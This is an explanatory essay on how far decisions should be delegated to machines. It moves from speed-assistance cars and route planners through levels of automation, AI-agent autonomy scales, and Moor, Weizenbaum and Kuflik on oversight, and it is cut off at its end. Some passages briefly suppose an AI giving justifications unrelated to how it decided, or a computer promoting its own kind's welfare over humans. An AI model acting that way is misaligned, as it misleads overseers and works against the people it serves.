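# How Far to Let Machines Decide, from Car Alerts and Maps to Life Support

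## What does it mean to hand a decision to a machine?

Delegating a decision means giving another person or a machine the authority to make it, within limits and usually with the option of taking that authority back. A thermostat decides when to run the boiler, a spam filter decides which messages a person never sees, and software now books travel and edits files for its users. Machines differ in how much of a decision they handle, from offering a piece of information to acting without telling anyone. Engineers call this the level of automation. The question of how high that level should be arises for decisions ranging from a car's speed to the withdrawal of life support.

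A driver is doing 80 km/h on a country road, approaching a village where the limit drops to 50. The car could respond in several ways, each more forceful than the last. It could show the new limit on the dashboard, beep if the driver passes the sign too fast, or push the accelerator pedal back against the driver's foot. It could cut engine power until the speed falls to 50, unless the driver overrides it by pressing the pedal harder. Or it could slow down and give the driver no way to override it.

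Most of these cars exist. European Union rules on "intelligent speed assistance" let manufacturers choose among a sound, a vibration, feedback through the accelerator pedal and control of the speed itself, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. The rules do not allow the car with no override. The European Transport Safety Council's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* explains that the driver must be able to override every type of system and switch it off for the current journey.

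A decision passes from the driver to the car somewhere between a dashboard warning symbol and a system the driver cannot override. It is hard to say exactly where, partly because "decision" can mean more than one thing.

### Making a choice and having the power to make it

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor distinguished a narrow sense of "decide" from a broad one. In the narrow sense, deciding is just selecting a course of action, as when a magician asks someone to pick any card and they pick one. In the broad sense, deciding also includes first finding out what the options are and weighing them against each other, as a checkers player normally does.

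Moor argued that computers can decide in the broad sense, not only in the narrow sense in which a tossed coin decides. His example was a checkers program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a polynomial, a weighted sum in which each term stood for some feature of the board. As it played, sometimes against itself, it adjusted the weights and tried out new features, and it eventually beat a human champion. A person could choose moves with the same polynomial, only more slowly, so the arithmetic is no reason to deny that the program decides. Moor did not think consciousness was necessary either, since people make complicated driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

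A route planner shows why the broad sense matters. The driver who taps the top route makes the decision in the narrow sense, but the planner found and ranked the routes, and its designers chose what to rank them by, often travel time. Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, pointed out in the National Academies' *The Ethics of Automation* that the fastest route can be more dangerous, with more intersections and unprotected left turns, or with children playing nearby. A driver who sees only arrival times isn't prompted to consider those risks.

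Moor also distinguished the ability to make a decision, which is competence, from the power to make it, which requires the right position and authority. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Moor used this distinction to answer the complaint that computers never really decide because people merely use them to decide. He argued that voters also use a president to make decisions, and the president still makes them.

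Machines are often able to make a decision without being given the power to do so. Moor described MYCIN, a medical program that used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for hospital patients with bacterial infections. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. It could also explain how it reached them. But it only advised physicians, who chose the treatment.

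Delegating a decision to a machine gives it power but need not change its ability. The beeping car and the car with no override could have the same camera and sign-reading software. People can also give power to a machine that lacks the ability, which is one reason Moor wanted them to ask for evidence of competence first. He warned that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

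### The ten levels of automation

The best-known attempt to measure how much a machine decides came from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely steered vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms for finding and handling objects on the seabed. No robot could do such work alone, so the practical question was how to let a computer do part of it. People then tended to think of a system as either automated or not, and Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, presents the 1978 study's levels of automation as a reply to that notion.

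Most later writers use a condensed version of the list. The right-hand column applies it to a route planner.

| Level | What the computer does | A route planner at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | The driver works out the way alone |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Shows every possible route |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows three routes |
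| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends a single route |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Changes the route once the driver taps "yes" |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Changes the route in ten seconds unless the driver taps "no" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Changes the route and announces it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Changes the route and mentions it only if the driver asks |
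| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Announces only the changes that it rates as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Sets the route and accepts no instructions |

The cars fit this list unevenly. The beep and the stiff pedal are at about level 4, since each prompts the driver to take one action but leaves the driver to take it, though the pedal does so more forcefully. The car that cuts power unless the driver objects is close to level 6, except that the chance to object comes while the car is already slowing. The car with no override is at level 7 or higher, depending largely on what it tells the driver. That is a little odd, because a driver who cannot override the car may not care much whether it announces what it is doing. The dashboard symbol doesn't fit naturally at any level. It does more than level 1, which offers no help, but it provides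 a fact rather than a set of options.

Some of the trouble comes from condensing the 1978 table. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the original and found three pages, with separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does. Its entries were small steps, such as requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and reporting on it. Its title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step." Later researchers applied the levels to whole jobs that people and machines do together. Sheridan remarked that readers had taken the published descriptions more seriously than anyone expected.

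### Four stages of a decision

Sheridan himself partly fixed this problem, with two colleagues. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system has a level for each stage instead of one level overall.

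The dashboard symbol now has a place. It is automation of the first stage and of nothing else.

| System | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard symbol | High: reads the limit | None | None | None |
| Beep | High | High: compares speed with limit | Low: urges one option | None |
| Power cut with override | High | High | High, unless the driver objects | High |
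| Route planner | High: collects traffic data | High: estimates travel times | Medium: ranks a few routes | None: the driver steers |
| Ordinary cruise control | Low: measures only the car's own speed | Low | None: the driver sets the speed | High: holds that speed |

The last two rows are nearly opposite. A route planner does nearly all of the thinking and none of the driving, while ordinary cruise control works the throttle but leaves the choice of speed to the driver. If each row were averaged into one number, both systems would land somewhere in the middle, and a buyer or regulator would learn almost nothing about either.

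The stages also help locate mistakes. If a car misreads a sign on a side road as the limit for the main road, the fault is in the gathering stage, and every later stage may work perfectly. How much an early error matters depends on how much of the later process is automated. The misreading causes an annoying noise in the car that beeps, but it slows the car with no override on a fast road.

### Action by consent and action by exception

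The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the person does nothing. At level 5, called action by consent, the machine carries out its proposal only if a person approves. At level 6, called action by exception, it goes ahead unless a person stops it, even if that person is distracted or asleep. The National Academies volume uses the same division for unmanned aircraft, alongside direct control, in which an operator controls the vehicle personally.

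For the car outside the village, consent would mean showing a message such as "Slow to 50?" and waiting for the answer. At 80 km/h, a car travels nearly 70 metres in the three seconds a driver might take to reply. Exception avoids this delay but sometimes slows a driver who had a good reason to keep going.

*Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who had met both arrangements at work. They strongly preferred consent, where automation acts only with their approval, most often because it left them in control. Their preference moved towards exception, where automation acts unless they veto it, when time was short, the workload was high, or the task was not critical. Using exception for non-critical tasks seems sensible. It is more questionable when pilots are rushed or busy, because a veto protects only a person who is paying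 attention, and a busy pilot has little attention to spare. The survey recorded preferences and did not test which arrangement is safer, but the pilots were not naive about automation, since 78.2% reported that it had surprised them at some point.

### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself, such as sending messages or changing files. A single request may lead to hundreds of small choices, so it is awkward to analyze an agent one step at a time. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) therefore asked what role the user plays while the agent works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five ways the work could go when the AI model, its tools, the computer and the request all stay the same. The request is for help in understanding the effect of generative AI on the US economy.

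As *operator*, the user plans the research and does much of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. It may propose actions unprompted, but it needs approval to carry them out.

When the user is a *collaborator*, the user and the agent plan together and divide the tasks. The user might keep the data analysis and give the agent the reading, and can take over the agent's tasks at any time.

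As a *consultant*, the user no longer has that direct control. The agent plans and carries out the research, and asks for the user's opinion on which literature to pursue. The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may not be able to edit the work directly.

The agent contacts an *approver* only when it is stuck or needs approval. It might need a password, or ask the user to confirm a report format it has already picked. In the consultant arrangement, it might instead ask the user to describe the report first.

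An *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other influence. The agent delivers a finished report.

Users give approval at both ends of this range. The operator approves whatever the agent proposes, while the approver signs off only on the few actions that someone has marked as consequential. Readers who see "approval" on a product page therefore learn little unless they also know how many actions require it and who chose them. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping and how an agent could reliably tell which actions are consequential.

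The word "consultant" describes nearly opposite arrangements on different scales. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the user, and the agent leads. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes another scale on which the consultant is the AI, which takes a substantial part but only when a human calls on it. Practitioners have taken up the user-centred version. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' five roles and requires stricter governance as the agent's autonomy rises.

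### What a single scale leaves out

Johnson and colleagues doubted that the levels in these scales form a proper order, although all of the scales suggest a single dial that turns from human to machine. A machine that fetches the options looks less autonomous than one that selects among them, but it may have more power over the decision if it can filter what it fetches and the person has no other way to learn what was available. For example, if a route planner never shows the scenic road, a driver who doesn't know about that road can't choose it.

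They also separated two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is working without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does in a living room. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, and their example of a machine with little of it was the Mars rover, which NASA engineers controlled tightly. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. A car that can follow an empty road but can't handle traffic is semi-autonomous at driving and fully autonomous at following empty roads.

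Companies that deploy AI agents face a version of Moor's distinction between ability and power. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), most of them engineers at ExxonMobil, score an agent on two five-level scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows it to do. Capability sets the maximum permission, but how much the agent gets within that limit depends partly on whether people can undo its actions. They can reverse a change to a code archive that keeps earlier versions, but a command to an industrial chemical process may be impossible to reverse. A highly capable agent may therefore get wide permission to change the code and very little to control the chemical process.

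Automation also varies in who can switch it on and off. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* treats this separately from which stage a machine takes over, and notes that the person, the computer or both can have this power. European speed assistance splits it by letting the driver turn the system off, but only until the end of the journey.

It helps to distinguish at least three things: execution, or how much of the work the machine does; involvement, or how much the person takes part along the way; and authority, or who has the final say. Ordinary users already seem to make these distinctions. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about AI agents for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. In many of the written answers, people favoured letting the AI carry out large parts of a task while a human kept some oversight or the final say.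 Describing that preference would take separate numbers for execution and authority.

The two most forceful cars on the road into the village show how far apart the scores can be. Both read the sign, compare the speeds and cut the power, and on most days the driver of either does nothing. They score the same on execution and, if the driver never objects, on involvement. They differ only in authority, and a driver might own the car for years before finding out which kind it is.

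## Is control over machines only a matter of degree?

The steps from a dashboard symbol to a car with no override are all fairly small. It is natural to suppose that the rest of the way, from speed limits up to prison sentences and hospital wards, consists of small steps too. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Machines already make decisions for people.
2. People accept this.
3. Graver decisions, such as whether to end life support, differ from these only in degree.
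4. So the question about any decision is how much of it to hand over, and people have to answer it case by case.

The AI researcher Raymond Perrault gave a version of this view in a collection of expert comments from Pew Research Center (2023). He argued that people should keep more control over a decision the more likely the system is to get it wrong and the more harm a mistake would do. This rule doesn't put any decision off limits to machines, however high the stakes.

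The conclusion can be read in two ways. On the modest reading, the fact that a machine would make a decision is never enough, by itself, to object to it, and anyone who objects has to look at the particular decision. The stronger reading adds that no class of decisions should be ruled out for machines in advance, so a parliament that forbids machines to sentence prisoners, for example, is making a mistake. The modest reading is appealing, and most of the dispute is about the stronger one.

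### Did anyone choose this?

Premise 1 seems true, at least for anyone who accepts Moor's broad sense of "decide". It is less clear that people chose to hand these decisions over, rather than discovering later that they were no longer making them.

In January 2017 a conference at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles for AI research. The sixteenth, on human control, is that humans should "choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and that the systems should serve objectives humans have chosen. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, asked several researchers what they thought of this principle and collected their answers in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017). Two of the researchers began by remarking on how hard the question was.

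Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, wondered how anyone could break the principle, since people build AI systems and so in some sense delegate every decision the systems make. He took the principle to mean that people should deliberately choose which decisions machines make. He gave the example of a walking robot, whose operator doesn't choose every joint angle or foothold but has agreed to leave those choices to the robot as long as they don't conflict with a higher command.

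Much of ordinary life fails that test. Introducing a survey of experts about the year 2035, Elon University says that people who adopt digital tools to streamline their lives are outsourcing some of their decision-making and autonomy to them. Few of those people probably chose which decisions to hand over. Someone who chooses a mail program for its search function, for example, also gets its spam filter.

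Susan Craw, who researches AI at Robert Gordon University in Aberdeen, objected to software that took the initiative, even to give help she might well have asked for. In the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Craw Interview*, she doubted she would adopt a new Google service that organised a user's email. She found it convenient but "kind of scary" that Google Maps had worked out which hotel she was staying in. She would much rather set things up herself and tell the software, "I want you to do this for me."

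Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville, told Conn that people had already surrendered control in many ways. Machines trade shares, run power plants and coordinate traffic lights, too fast and with too many variables for people to have meaningful control. He said machines make more than 85% of stock trades, but gave no source. He thought people don't mind as long as the machines decide as people would have with enough intelligence, data and time. People want to intervene only where the machines' decisions differ from those, and working out where that happens is the unsolved problem of aligning machines with human values.

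If Yampolskiy is right, premise 2 is true but gives the argument little support. People may accept a machine's decision because they considered it and approved, never noticed it, or saw no practical way to refuse. Only considered approval is much of a reason to hand over more. Paul Saffo, another expert in Pew Research Center's collection, warned that the people who manage AI systems would grant everyone else "just enough agency to keep you from noticing your captivity". This is a forecast, not evidence that it has happened, but people in that position would presumably report that they were content.

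Approving one kind of machine decision, even after careful thought, doesn't easily justify approving another. People have good reasons to let a map choose the route, since a bad route delays them ten minutes and they find out about it the same day, but those reasons are specific to routes.

Yampolskiy's examples also count somewhat against the view that control is only a matter of degree. When a trading decision has to come within milliseconds, no person can approve or veto it, which rules out both action by consent and action by exception. The only two options left are to let the machine act alone or to do without that kind of trading.

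### Delegating one thing without delegating everything

Greene's bigger worry was about machines that behave flexibly. With such a machine, he asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" He compared it to an employee whose boss describes a problem and says to figure it out. The boss assumes, without saying so, that the employee won't murder anybody, break the law or spend all of the company's money on one small problem. These assumptions are loose, but they matter a great deal.

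This weakens the argument's conclusion more than its premises. People can decide case by case only when there are distinct cases to consider. A route planner provides them because it makes one type of decision over and over. But an AI agent that a shopkeeper has told to sort out a late delivery may have to decide whether to write to the supplier, how sharply to word the message, whether to ask for a refund and whether to cancel the order and buy elsewhere. The shopkeeper didn't weigh these decisions one at a time and could not have listed them all beforehand. The shopkeeper gave the agent discretion over a range of decisions whose limits nobody had defined. The shopkeeper could ask to approve the important ones, but then something has to identify them, a problem that Feng and colleagues left open.

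Employers cope because employees already share most of the background assumptions, and conscience, the law and the fear of dismissal cover much of the rest. For a machine, one substitute is a short list of things it must never do, whatever the task. Anthropic has done something like this for its AI model Claude, in a document it calls a constitution. According to an essay from the Prindle Institute, Anthropic generally prefers "good values and judgment over strict rules", reasoning that rigid rules ignore context. The document still includes "some things we think Claude should never do".

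This is awkward for the strong reading of the argument, which says that judging each case on its merits can replace lines drawn in advance. Judging open-ended systems case by case seems to require a few such lines.

### Weizenbaum's difference of kind

The most direct objection to premise 3, that graver decisions differ only in degree, is older than any of these systems. Joseph Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding from choosing. He used "deciding" to mean calculation, which people can program. Choosing is the product of judgment, which comes from living a human life, and no amount of added calculation turns into judgment. On this view, picking a route and sentencing a prisoner differ in kind. A machine can fully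 do the first by calculating, but sentencing requires judgment, so a machine that calculates a sentence is doing a different job, even if its output looks the same.

In a passage that Moor quotes, Weizenbaum conceded that computers might even reach "correct" verdicts, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept." He thought of computers as outsiders to human affairs, much as a visitor can be an outsider to another culture. He called it "a monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer.

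Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A physician visiting a community that has no medicine may make better medical decisions than anyone who lives there, and a computer may be very good at treating bacterial infections even though it will never catch one. He also found the word "bases" unclear, since it could refer to the computer's internal workings or to the justifications it offers, and Weizenbaum had not shown that people must always reject either. A computer judge could conceivably support its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice.

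This reply seems right about competence, since people rely on doctors without knowing anything about what goes on in their neurons. But it doesn't answer one version of Weizenbaum's point. Someone facing prison may want a judge who understands what losing ten years is like and who could in principle be put on trial too. Showing that a machine's verdicts are accurate, or even that it would pass exactly the same sentence, doesn't address that wish.

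Weizenbaum's position still has defenders, usually in a softer form. The philosopher Martin Peterson, in Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025), holds that AI can mimic human decision-making but cannot make truly moral choices, since it is not a moral agent. Still, he thinks people can align it, as a tool, with values such as fairness and safety. This permits a lot that Weizenbaum would have refused. If the machine is a tool, a judge who uses it is still the one choosing. How much the judge can rely on it before "using" is no longer the right word seems to be a question of degree again.

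Patrick Lin answered the Asilomar principle by saying that the need for human control depends on the decision, and he wouldn't insist on it for everything. But his example in Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017) points to a difference in when people and machines decide, however grave the decision. If a driver sees a wreck ahead, swerves by reflex and hits another car, nobody blames the driver, who had no time for malice or forethought. If a self-driving car makes the same swerve with the same result, somebody programmed the response beforehand or a neural network settled it in training. The injury then starts to look premeditated, which the law treats quite differently from an accident.

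Lin somewhat exaggerates the contrast between his two drivers. An engineer who puts up a crash barrier also knows that some cars will hit it, and we don't call those injuries premeditated. Still, the human driver swerves by reflex while the programmed car follows a policy, and we can sensibly ask for the reasons behind a policy, but not a reflex. A scale from trivial to grave would put both swerves at the same point because the stakes are the same.

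### Moor's empirical test

Moor's position fits the degree view well, because he wanted evidence to settle most of these questions. He thought how well a computer handles a given type of decision was an empirical matter, and in 1979 nobody knew the answer for most types. He was equally unconvinced by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 forecast that machines would match the range of the human mind "in the visible future" and by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's view that significant further progress was extremely unlikely. DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules, was as good as the best humans on certain families of molecules but performed at a novice's level or below in the rest of chemistry. Moor added that computers were poor at puns, and their improvement since then is consistent with his view that such abilities have to be tested.

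How to assess a decision-maker depends on how clear the standards are for the decision. Betting on horses has a clear standard, so a bettor who keeps picking winners need not explain how. Choosing a career and grading essays have fuzzy standards. No one can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, so assessing the professor depends more on the reasons for each grade. Most decisions lie between these extremes. Moor put Weizenbaum's examples, the judge and the psychiatrist, among the fuzzy cases and concluded that people could assess a computer in those roles by examining its justifications.

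There is a continuum here, but moving along it changes what kind of evidence one needs as well as how much. A map program's predicted arrival times can be checked against the clock. For a decision about life support, there may be no later event that shows it was correct, so it has to be judged by the reasons for it. A machine's stated reasons have also become weaker evidence than they were for MYCIN, which could show the rules it had applied. A current language model can write a fluent justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. The philosopher Susan Schneider remarked in Conn's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017) that it was already sometimes difficult to understand why a deep learning system had made a particular decision.

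Moor worried about a cruder kind of bluffing. In his example, a company spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer only listed the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. Moor wrote that "the computer says so" should carry no weight unless someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence at making that decision.

He then considered three general limits on computers and rejected each of them by finding a case in which it would do harm.

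| Proposed limit | Why it is tempting | Moor's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| No decisions that humans want to make | A computer that told people which shoe to put on first would make life worse | A computer whose medical decisions saved many more lives |
| No decisions that humans make better | Nobody wants the less competent party making life-or-death choices | Dull or dangerous work, such as long space flights, where sparing people is worth some loss of skill |
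| No decisions that humans cannot override | Science fiction is full of machines that take over | Self-driving cars that are much safer than people, where accidents soar whenever people override them |

These cases show that all of the limits have exceptions, but they don't show that the limits are bad rules. "Stop at red lights" has exceptions, yet a town would be unwise to invite drivers to consider each light on its merits. A rule with exceptions can do better than individual judgment when the people judging are hurried, biased or under pressure. Moor himself expected economic incentives to discourage people from even asking about competence. The self-driving example also assumes that somebody has already measured what happens when people override the cars, which means people must have been able to override them for some time.

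Craw's view of aircraft was close to his. For most purposes she wanted software to wait for instructions, but when the Future of Life Institute's interviewer raised the case of automation that flies better than pilots do, she said she would almost want the automatic system in control by default, with the pilot able to take over. She wanted more automation in a plane than in an inbox, even though the stakes are higher in a plane. Perrault's formula can allow for this because it counts the risk of the system being wrong as well as the consequences. But that means the seriousness of the consequences isn't enough to determine how much control a machine should have.

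### Can people keep the basic values for themselves?

Despite his empiricism, Moor ruled out one kind of decision for computers. They should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or the priorities among them. His list of basic values included human life and happiness, the reduction of suffering, and the search for truth. We judge every other decision by these values, and by definition we have nothing more basic by which to judge them. A computer that began to promote the welfare of computers to the detriment of humans would have changed the standard by which it was supposed to be judged. He thought we would lose little by this prohibition, since people seldom change their basic values anyway.

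Deborah Johnson, a scholar of computer ethics, argues in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025) that the line is impossible to hold because of the nature of values and the way they run through computer decision-making. One good example is Lin's complaint to Conn about health apps that failed to track women's periods because the men who programmed them hadn't thought of it. Nobody had set those apps up to decide whose health mattered. A route planner that ranks by travel time likewise puts speed ahead of quiet streets, whether or not anyone intended it to.

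Moor has a partial defence, because in both examples people set the values, however carelessly, and the software only applied them. The trouble is that he also included priorities. Preserving life and reducing suffering are both on his list, and for some patients on a ventilator they conflict. A decision about life support may then be little more than deciding which comes first. If people have fixed the priority beforehand, in enough detail to settle the patient's case, a machine following their instructions only applies it. But instructions are rarely that detailed, and some of the ranking is then left to whatever fills the gap. So either his exemption is narrow and computers get to settle conflicts between basic values, or it is wide and a large share of the gravest decisions stays with people. Moor assumed it was narrow, but the reason he gave for having it favours the wide version.

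The line between applying a goal and choosing one is also unclear. Conn observed that most of us let Google Maps choose the route but would not want the car to choose the destination. The car might correctly infer that its passenger wants to eat, yet most people have a particular restaurant in mind. The restaurant is the goal of the route, but it is also partly a means of getting dinner.

### Oversight, and the crossword

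Kuflik argued in *Computers in control* (1999) that people who run their own lives can reasonably defer to greater expertise, human or computer, but cannot reasonably give up background oversight. They must be ready to review, at least periodically, whether the expert is still working as they authorised it to, and to take the authority back if it isn't. This is much less demanding than approving each decision. The same requirement applies to a spam filter and a hospital system, so no one has to determine the point at which decisions become grave.

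It does rely on people being able to carry out the review. Kuflik warned that people who rely on programmed computers until they lose touch with the experience and insight behind the programming will magnify their own fallibility. Schneider told Conn that the traditional methods of verification seem to break down when people delegate to a system vastly smarter than they are. Moor would answer that a good enough record justifies trust even if no one examines how the system works. But Schneider pictured a system that constantly rewrites its own code, so its past record may come from what was in effect a different program. She suggested having humans with enhanced brains deal with the machine, but admitted that one would then have to hope the enhanced humans were trustworthy.

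If delegation requires background oversight, control over machines is not only a matter of degree. An owner may gradually check a machine less often as it grows more capable, and that is a difference of degree. But once nobody could tell whether the machine had gone wrong, the owner has given the decision away rather than delegated it.

Kuflik also argued that some tasks, such as choosing a present for a friend or solving the daily crossword, are a person's own to do even when a computer would do them better. Very little depends on either task, so anyone who ranked decisions by how serious they are would hand these over first. But having a computer fill in the crossword isn't a more efficient way of doing it. Kuflik held that it can matter how an outcome comes about and who brings it about, and that a meaningful life requires people to use their own faculties. The shoe in the table above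 is a similar case.

It is hard to say how far this extends. Some people enjoy driving for its own sake, as others enjoy crosswords, and some would gladly never choose a present again. These differences are a reason to let people decide for themselves what to keep doing, rather than to impose a ban.

### The heap of sand

Even if every scale is smooth, and nobody can name the point between route planning and life support where handing a decision to a machine becomes wrong, there may still be a line between acceptable and unacceptable uses.

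Control over machines may not be only a matter of degree, as an ancient Greek puzzle suggests. The puzzle is called the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and if some number of grains is not a heap, adding one more doesn't make it one. Applying that rule 999,999 times leads to the conclusion that a million grains are not a heap either. That conclusion is false, even though the starting point is true and the reasoning is elementary. The rule must therefore be wrong somewhere, although nobody can say at which grain.

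The argument about machines takes the same form when someone extends it to life support. They rank 101 decisions from number 0, choosing a route, to number 100, withdrawing life support, with each very slightly graver than the one before. They then argue that handing over number 0 is fine, and that if handing over one decision is fine, so is handing over the next, so handing over number 100 is fine too. An opponent can start from the other end and argue that handing over number 100 is wrong, and that if handing over one decision is wrong, so is handing over the one just below it, so nobody may use a route planner. The same form of reasoning supports both conclusions equally well, so it gives no reason to believe either.

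Philosophers disagree about what exactly goes wrong. One school believes there is a precise number of grains at which a heap begins and that we can't know it. Another holds that "heap" has many acceptable precise meanings, each with its own cut-off. A third lets truth itself come in degrees, and this is the one that should appeal most to somebody who thinks that control is a matter of degree. Say that "handing over decision *k* is acceptable" is true to degree 1 − *k*/100, so that it is wholly true of the route and wholly false of life support. Under a rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a statement of the form "if A, then B" falls short of full truth by however much B is less true than A. Each link in the chain therefore has a truth of 0.99, which is why each looks so reasonable. Each also loses a hundredth. After 100 links nothing is left, and the conclusion can be completely false.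 (Handovers that are each acceptable may add up in a similar way.)

The continuum fallacy is inferring that two things don't really differ because no sharp boundary separates them. Day and night differ even though dusk falls between them. A village has good reason to set a speed limit of 50 km/h, although nothing in particular happens to a car between 50 and 51, and laws in general favour sharp lines because officials have to enforce them. It is fair to ask someone who proposes a limit on machines exactly where they would draw it, but failing to give an exact answer doesn't refute the proposal.

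It doesn't support the proposal either. Anyone who wants a line has to justify drawing it roughly there, and the seriousness of the decision has turned out to be a weak reason, since people may sensibly want more automation in a plane than in an inbox.

### Reversibility, scope and whose values

Better reasons come from other ways in which decisions differ. Each of these also varies by degrees.

One difference is whether people can undo the result. A driver on the wrong road can turn round, but some of the industrial commands that Zheng and colleagues had in mind are permanent, and death is the extreme case. Reversibility also matters to the case-by-case method, because the sensible way to find out how much authority to hand over is to hand over a little, watch the results, and take it back if they are bad. When the harm is permanent, taking authority back protects only later patients. Some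 decisions may have no next case. Yampolskiy's list of what machines already control included, in some cases, military nuclear response, and nobody can build up the kind of record that Moor wanted for that decision under real conditions.

Decisions also differ in scope. Suppose 1,000 physicians each see one patient with a certain condition, and each has an independent 1% chance of misjudging it. About ten patients will suffer. Now suppose all 1,000 physicians follow one program, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes it misjudge every such patient. The expected number of mistakes is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. Comparing average error rates would miss this difference. The flaw is also less likely to be noticed, because no colleague is reaching a different answer.

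Control also depends on whose values the machine applies. If a route planner ranks routes by speed and the driver prefers quiet roads, the driver can see the mismatch and ignore the advice. The driver set the goal and chose to delegate the decision. An unconscious patient cannot compare a program's priorities with their own, and someone else delegated the decision to it. "We let machines decide things for us" then means something different, because the people who let the machine decide are not the person it decides for.

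A machine can score badly on any one of these without much harm, because the others compensate. If a decision is irreversible but each hospital makes it separately, the hospitals can compare results. If one program serves everyone but its errors are reversible, people can complain and get them corrected. But when a decision is irreversible, one program makes it for everybody, and it rests on values the people affected had no part in choosing, all the usual ways of catching a mistake are gone. Differences of degree can add up to a difference in kind, just as water cools one degree at a time and still freezes.

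Premise 3 is therefore acceptable only if the word "only" is removed. The modest conclusion still follows, because the fact that a machine would be deciding is not enough to condemn the arrangement, and people have to look at what the decision is like. The strong conclusion, that no class of decisions should be off limits in advance, doesn't follow. People who look carefully at a class of decisions may settle on a rule because they find that the cases share the same dangers, or that their own judgment under pressure is too poor to reopen the matter each time. For example, a parent may tell a child never to get into a stranger's car even though the parent knows that most strangers are harmless.

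Kuflik's requirement of background oversight is a good candidate for such a rule, because it leaves people free to hand over almost anything they can still check and take back. It would have little bearing on the crossword. It would rule out some handovers that look attractive when judged only by average results, including any to a system so far beyond its users that they could no longer tell whether it had failed.

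## How did cars and maps take over small decisions?

Kuflik's background oversight works only if people know which decisions they have handed over and can take them back. Cars and route planners are good test cases for whether people can do this. People handed decisions to them in small steps over decades, and insurers and safety agencies have measured many of the effects.

Ordinary cruise control was an early step. It holds a speed the driver has set and turns off when the driver touches the brake. Adaptive cruise control also measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and slows down to keep a gap, so the car decides how fast to go from moment to moment, within the driver's settings. Drivers who use it leave longer gaps and change lanes less, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a research body funded by American insurers.

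Later features moved other decisions, and the driver was not always the one who chose to move them.

| Feature | What the car now decides | Who chose this | How a person undoes it | SAE level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane or collision warning | When a danger is worth mentioning | Carmaker, later regulators | Ignore it or switch it off | 0 |
| Automatic emergency braking | Whether to brake at the last moment | Carmaker, later regulators | Override it; some cars have no off switch | 0 |
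| Adaptive cruise control | Speed and following distance | Driver, on each trip | Brake or switch it off | 1 |
| Adaptive cruise with lane centring | Steering within the lane as well | Driver, on each trip | Steer, brake or switch it off | 2 |
| Driverless taxi | All of the driving | Company, with official permission | Ask it to pull over, or don't book it | 4 |

The last column uses the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0 the car only warns or steps in briefly. At Level 1 it continuously helps with either speed or steering, and at Level 2 it helps with both while a person supervises. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but someone has to sit in the driver's seat and take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no supervision within set conditions, such as a particular city. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere in any conditions, but none exists.

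SAE levels are based on who does the sustained driving, so they are a poor measure of how much a single intervention matters. Emergency braking may make the most important driving decision of someone's year, but it still counts as Level 0. According to the map company TomTom, speed assistance is Level 0 if it only warns the driver and Level 1 if it slows the car.

### From warning to braking

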